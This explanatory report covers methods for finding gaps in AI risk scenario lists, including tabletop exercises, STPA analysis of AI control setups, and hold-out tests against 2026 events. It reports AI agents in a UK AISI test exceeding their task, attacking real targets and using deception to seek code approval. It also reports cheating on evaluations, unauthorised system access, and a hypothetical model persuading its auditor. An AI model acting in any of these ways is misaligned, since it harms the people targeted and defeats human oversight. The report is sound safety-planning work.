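Developers use thresholds to decide when to add safeguards. Governments and hospitals can use exercises to learn what they would have to do if those safeguards failed, which the thresholds don't specify.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency held two tabletop exercises in 2024 on security incidents involving AI systems, with participants from government and industry. The second exercise concerned an incident in the financial sector. In January 2025 the agency used the lessons in a playbook on how companies can voluntarily share information about such incidents. Most of the pandemic exercises did not produce results this quickly, though the playbook would be of limited use if a developer could not shut down its model.

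Researchers have explored more extreme events in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which teams act as governments and companies competing to build advanced AI. The organisers have run it dozens of times and report that races between the teams tend to be destabilising. Like Event 201, the game is better suited to educating leaders than to finding faults in a particular agency's procedures.

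Companies have published little about rehearsals of their own. NVIDIA's framework mentions regular safety drills. OpenAI has a plan for AI safety incidents that covers detection, investigation, containment and reports to the authorities, but its public summary does not mention practising the plan.

A first exercise can be simple. Richard Clarke learned from a single paper exercise that the military had no ready way to get permission to shoot down a hijacked jet. A developer could ask its staff who is allowed to withdraw a widely used model at three in the morning, how long that would take, and which customers would lose a service they depend on. The first question may be the hardest to answer, because Stelling and colleagues found that many frameworks leave it unclear who has the final say over measures such as pausing development.

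## Testing a list of AI risk scenarios for gaps

Of the methods for finding missing scenarios, the kind of structured questioning used in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a newer relative of HAZOP, carries over to AI best. Analysts who use STPA look for ways that accidents could arise from the instructions people and machines give each other and the information that comes back, as well as from broken parts. A developer that asks who may withdraw a model at three in the morning has already started this analysis. Hold-out tests also work, though so far only on a tiny scale. Overlap estimates and the Good–Turing rule produce numbers that look more reassuring than they should.

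### Questioning the controls around a model

STPA has four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, meaning the states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. Second, they draw a diagram showing what each controller, human or machine, controls and what feedback it receives. Third, they check whether each control action could cause a hazard in any of four ways: by not being taken, by being taken when it does harm, by coming at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or by lasting too long or not long enough. They call each such case an "unsafe control action", and in the last stage they work out why it might happen.

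Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied the method to an imaginary AI company that lets a language model work on confidential code without knowing whether the model is trustworthy. A weaker but trusted model screens the work, a human auditor checks suspicious cases, and a safety team can shut everything down. Mylius listed six losses, took 18 hazards from an existing threat model, and followed one of them, in which the model sends confidential data out of the company. The numbering of the control actions runs to at least 24, so the four questions produce at least

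24 × 4 = 96 prompts.

During a leak, the team might fail to order the model shut down, or might give the order too late. It might also order a shutdown when there is no leak, or keep the model off long after solving the problem. Mylius explored the late shutdown, in which the team notices the leak but lets the model finish because the research is urgent, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers. In another scenario, the model persuades the auditor to approve harmful work, which can happen only if the model can communicate with the auditor and the auditor is open to persuasion. In a third, a command to clear the model's memory fails because of a bug, and nobody has arranged to check that it worked.

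Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured methods may miss. The evidence is thin. Mylius compared the STPA results with a published sketch of a safety argument for the same system, which was not meant to be exhaustive, and no second team tried an ordinary brainstorm on the same problem. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. A pilot at Google is more encouraging, though it examined conventional software rather than AI. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a service, and Google says that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

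A more basic limit is that analysts start from losses and hazards somebody has already named. STPA can reveal new ways for a company to lose its code, and Mylius hopes the results will sometimes point to new domains, but the four questions don't require analysts to look for one. HAZOP has the same weakness, but STPA has one advantage over it for AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that the older methods suit bounded, predictable systems and work less well for general-purpose AI. An STPA team can diagram the organisation around a model, which people understand much better than the model's internals, without analysing the internals themselves.

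In other industries, the results of a hazard analysis go into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and some AI developers now refer to them in their frameworks. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that people writing safety cases for AI have not settled which hazardous events to identify. For example, training a model towards a slightly wrong goal could count as a hazard whenever it happens, only if it could kill thousands of people or cost billions of dollars, or only if the model is also scheming against its developers. Until someone decides, two companies can each argue convincingly that their models are safe while covering different dangers.

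Feakins and colleagues also complain that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a finished model and pay little attention to decisions during development. Their worked example, which is only an illustration, argues that a system will not have a catastrophic impact because two hazardous events, deceptive models and help with weapons, have been addressed. Even if the argument is sound on both, a third event could make its conclusion false.

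### An overlap estimate on published lists

Estimating overlap requires lists whose entries someone has already matched, and the MIT AI Risk Repository provides them. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) collected 777 risks from 43 documents, and the current version has 1,725 risks from 74. The repository sorts the risks into 24 subdomains, such as fraud, loss of privacy and "multi-agent risks", which arise when AI systems interact. On average, a document covers eight of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all.

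Two of the documents are 2024 lists from bodies with little in common, the American standards agency NIST and the Chinese standards committee TC260. NIST's list covers 10 subdomains and TC260's covers 15, with seven on both. The estimated total is

10 × 15 ÷ 7 ≈ 21.

Together the lists cover 18 subdomains and miss at least six that appear in the other documents, including concentration of power and multi-agent risks. An estimate based on the 18 would put the number missing at about three.

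Another two are reports from 2024 and 2025 whose first author is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Here the estimate goes badly wrong.

| | NIST and TC260 | Bengio 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subdomains on each list | 10 and 15 | 11 and 11 |
| On both lists | 7 | 10 |
| Estimated total | 21 | 12 |
| Covered by at least one list | 18 | 12 |
| Apparently missing | 3 | 0 |
| Missing from the repository's 24 | 6 | 12 |

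The second calculation suggests that no subdomains are missing, when half of them are. The two reports share a first author and cover the same subject a year apart, so the overlap mostly shows how little the list changed. Lists by unconnected writers can also overlap for this calculation's purposes more than independent lists would, because people who write AI risk lists tend to read one another's work and borrow categories. Even the 21 is therefore a minimum, and so is the 24, which includes only risks named in the 74 documents. The counts also depend on how the researchers classified each document, and Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that having two people code everything would have reduced errors.

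The Good–Turing rule is no help here, because the researchers adjusted their categories until the documents fitted. The rule estimates the chance that the next entry belongs to a new subdomain from the number of subdomains that have appeared exactly once. Every subdomain appears in at least two documents, so the estimate is zero, which cannot be right.

The repository's growth is slightly better evidence. MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) records that the team added 31 documents between August 2024 and December 2025. The number of risks more than doubled, but the number of subdomains rose only from 23 to 24. By the stopping rule suggested earlier, the list looks nearly complete, but its subdomains are very broad. One combines cyber attacks, weapons and mass harm, and no planner could prepare for all of those in the same way.

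### Two events from 2026 as a hold-out test

A small hold-out test can use four lists from before mid-2026: the December 2025 version of the repository, OpenAI's 2025 framework, the 2025 European code of practice, and Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework. Anthropic's current policy dates from July 2026, which is too late.

The first event took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ran a cyber security challenge 122 times in July, using seven models. In 10 of the runs, an AI agent went beyond the task and acted against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. One model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of them. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used deception to seek approval. A human reviewer rejected the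 code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

Three of the four lists include the general danger, as misalignment or loss of control. OpenAI tracked the model's hacking ability but only studied some related forms of misbehaviour. The lists were much weaker on how the event came about. In the repository, 76% of entries on cyber attacks and weapons have a human cause and 14% have an AI cause. Only 13% of all entries concern the time before a model's release. An AI that attacks strangers on its own initiative during a test is therefore in the minority for both cause and timing. Slattery and colleagues had warned, however, that too much attention to released models could hide dangers in development.

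Ziosi and colleagues found a similar gap in company frameworks, which focus on what a model can do and tends to do, and less on how people set it up and what it can access. The set-up was decisive in July, and UK AISI admits that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and was too slow to revisit that decision as models improved.

UK AISI had not anticipated the extent or severity of the attacks. The software developer Simon Willison called them "entirely unsurprising" given how AISI had arranged the test, though he was writing with hindsight. But on 21 July, a week before it discovered the incident, AISI had reported cheating in every one of its cyber capability evaluations. Anyone who then asked what cheating might look like with internet access would have been close to the right scenario. A week is little time to act on a published finding, but the institute's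 staff presumably knew the results earlier.

The second event is the announcement of 5 December 2026. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and saw no immediate threat to the public.

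A mathematical discovery that weakens an algorithm fits the lists only if one reads "cyber attacks" very broadly. OpenAI's thresholds concern attacks on defended systems, and the repository's subdomains cover attacks by people and security holes in AI systems. Such a discovery, by contrast, can weaken every product that uses the algorithm, and repairing one program doesn't protect the others. One of the repository's 1,725 individual entries may come closer. But Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist, and somebody who did so would probably not have thought of such a discovery.

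The world was nevertheless partly prepared, by luck. Governments had already adopted new encryption standards because they feared quantum computers, and the two companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards. Preparations for a listed danger may therefore work against an unlisted one in this case, although they did not in British pandemic planning.

| | AISI test, July 2026 | Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 |
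|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Named on three lists, partly covered on the fourth | Covered only by a broad reading of "cyber attacks" |
| Mechanism | Deception listed, but attacks by a model under test seldom considered | Mathematical discovery absent from the main categories |
| Scale | Far below the catastrophes that company frameworks address | Unknown, because the companies withheld the details |
| Capabilities | Needed live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which this test lacked | Needs replacement algorithms, which exist because of quantum computers |
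| Action | AISI had not reconsidered internet access | Move to new standards already planned for another reason |

Two events are far too few to estimate a success rate. If a list contained only half of all future events, it would still match both by luck a quarter of the time. The test also breaks the rules set out earlier, because the events were already famous and the grading came after the outcomes were known. Adding more incidents from the same summer would not help much. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, but these resemble AISI's case so closely that they hardly count as separate events.

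### Obstacles particular to AI

The German hospital could check its radiotherapy list against 15 months of reports because radiotherapy changed little in that time, but AI models change within months. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed sabotage. By July AISI was testing newer models on a different task, so the April result was weak evidence of how those models would behave. Souly and colleagues also named the coverage of their scenarios as a limitation.

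People also change the system after its developers have analysed it. Criminals look for methods that the safeguards do not cover, and ordinary customers also change what it can do. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a model's abilities depend on the instructions and tools it receives and on the products around it. A list of risk scenarios drawn up before release may therefore not match the system people end up using.

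Unlike a flood, an AI model may behave differently when it is being tested. Souly and colleagues tried to address this, and none of their models could reliably tell records of the simulated work from records of real use, but they still list models' awareness of testing as a limitation. The usual worry is that a model will behave well only while someone is watching. The incidents of 2026 raise the possibility that a model could also behave worse in a test than it would at work, because it treats real people as part of a game. Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. UK AISI could not establish when, or whether, its agent had distinguished real targets from fictional ones.

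Short tests may also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before using the model widely inside the company. According to Anthropic, the most worrying behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use.

The last obstacle is the shortage of disasters. Smaller incidents are common, and by 2024 one public database had over 3,000 cases of actual or near harm. But such databases depend on voluntary reports, and Ziosi and colleagues note that they may favour whatever attracts public attention. The Good–Turing rule, if applied to these databases, would partly measure how soon newspapers will report something new. The rule could be useful for common harms if a developer applied it to its own complete records, but it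 would hardly help with catastrophes.

### Replaying incidents and generating scenarios

AI is in some ways easier to study than floods or pandemics, because test runs leave transcripts and investigators can count the runs in which nothing happened. Anthropic searched its old transcripts for signs of internet access and used its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. The company was checking its own records with its own model, and a search for internet access will not find other kinds of trouble. Even so, nobody has a comparable count of uneventful runs for pandemic exercises.

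Researchers can also run an incident again. If a model misbehaves in one run out of 100, the chance of seeing it at least once in 300 runs is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

Investigators who replay an AI incident can change one condition at a time, such as internet access or the wording of the task. This isn't possible with a natural disaster, since nobody can rerun the Fukushima tsunami with the generators on higher ground. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that, in replays of this kind, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks. A replay is convincing only if the model is still available and reacts as it did the first time, so investigators need to preserve the set-up exactly.

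Language models could also write scenarios. Mylius thinks that STPA suits them because it divides the work into small tasks that people can check. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure whether AI-generated scenarios fill gaps that human teams leave. The nearest evidence is about classifying documents. *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, from Georgetown University's CSET, compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used the chosen model to classify more than 950. "Governance failure" was among the most covered risks in the results. But the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on that finding, because the model had not understood the category well enough. A planner who relied on it could have missed a real gap.

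Scenarios from a model may also miss the same risks as the documents it learned from. Planners could treat the model as one more team and check how much its list adds to theirs. They could also give it a fairer hold-out test than they could give people, because a model whose training data ended in 2025 contains no information about the events of 2026 unless it can look them up. Researchers could ask it for 100 scenarios, set rules for what counts as a match, and then check whether any scenario matches either event. The people judging the matches would still have hindsight.

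### What a developer could publish

Outsiders cannot judge a list from its headings. At a minimum, they would need four things from the developer:

- every domain and scenario it considered, with dates, and the list of rejected domains suggested earlier
- the method it used to search, and whether the search covered testing and internal use as well as released products
- the assumptions behind its decisions, such as "this model can safely have internet access", and what would make it reconsider them
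- all serious incidents and near misses since the last version, with the number of runs or users they came from and whether each was on the list

Mylius asks developers to publish their method of hazard analysis and suggests sharing detailed scenarios with governments for tabletop exercises. Those details could help an attacker, so a company might reasonably publish a general description of its scenarios and show the rest to a regulator, but it has less excuse for withholding its method.

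Stelling and colleagues calculated that a developer that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 54%, and the frameworks they scored described no search for new domains that others could copy. The record of incidents would probably be the most useful of the four items, because an outsider could use it to work out each year what share of a company's incidents had been on its list, as the German researchers did for radiotherapy.
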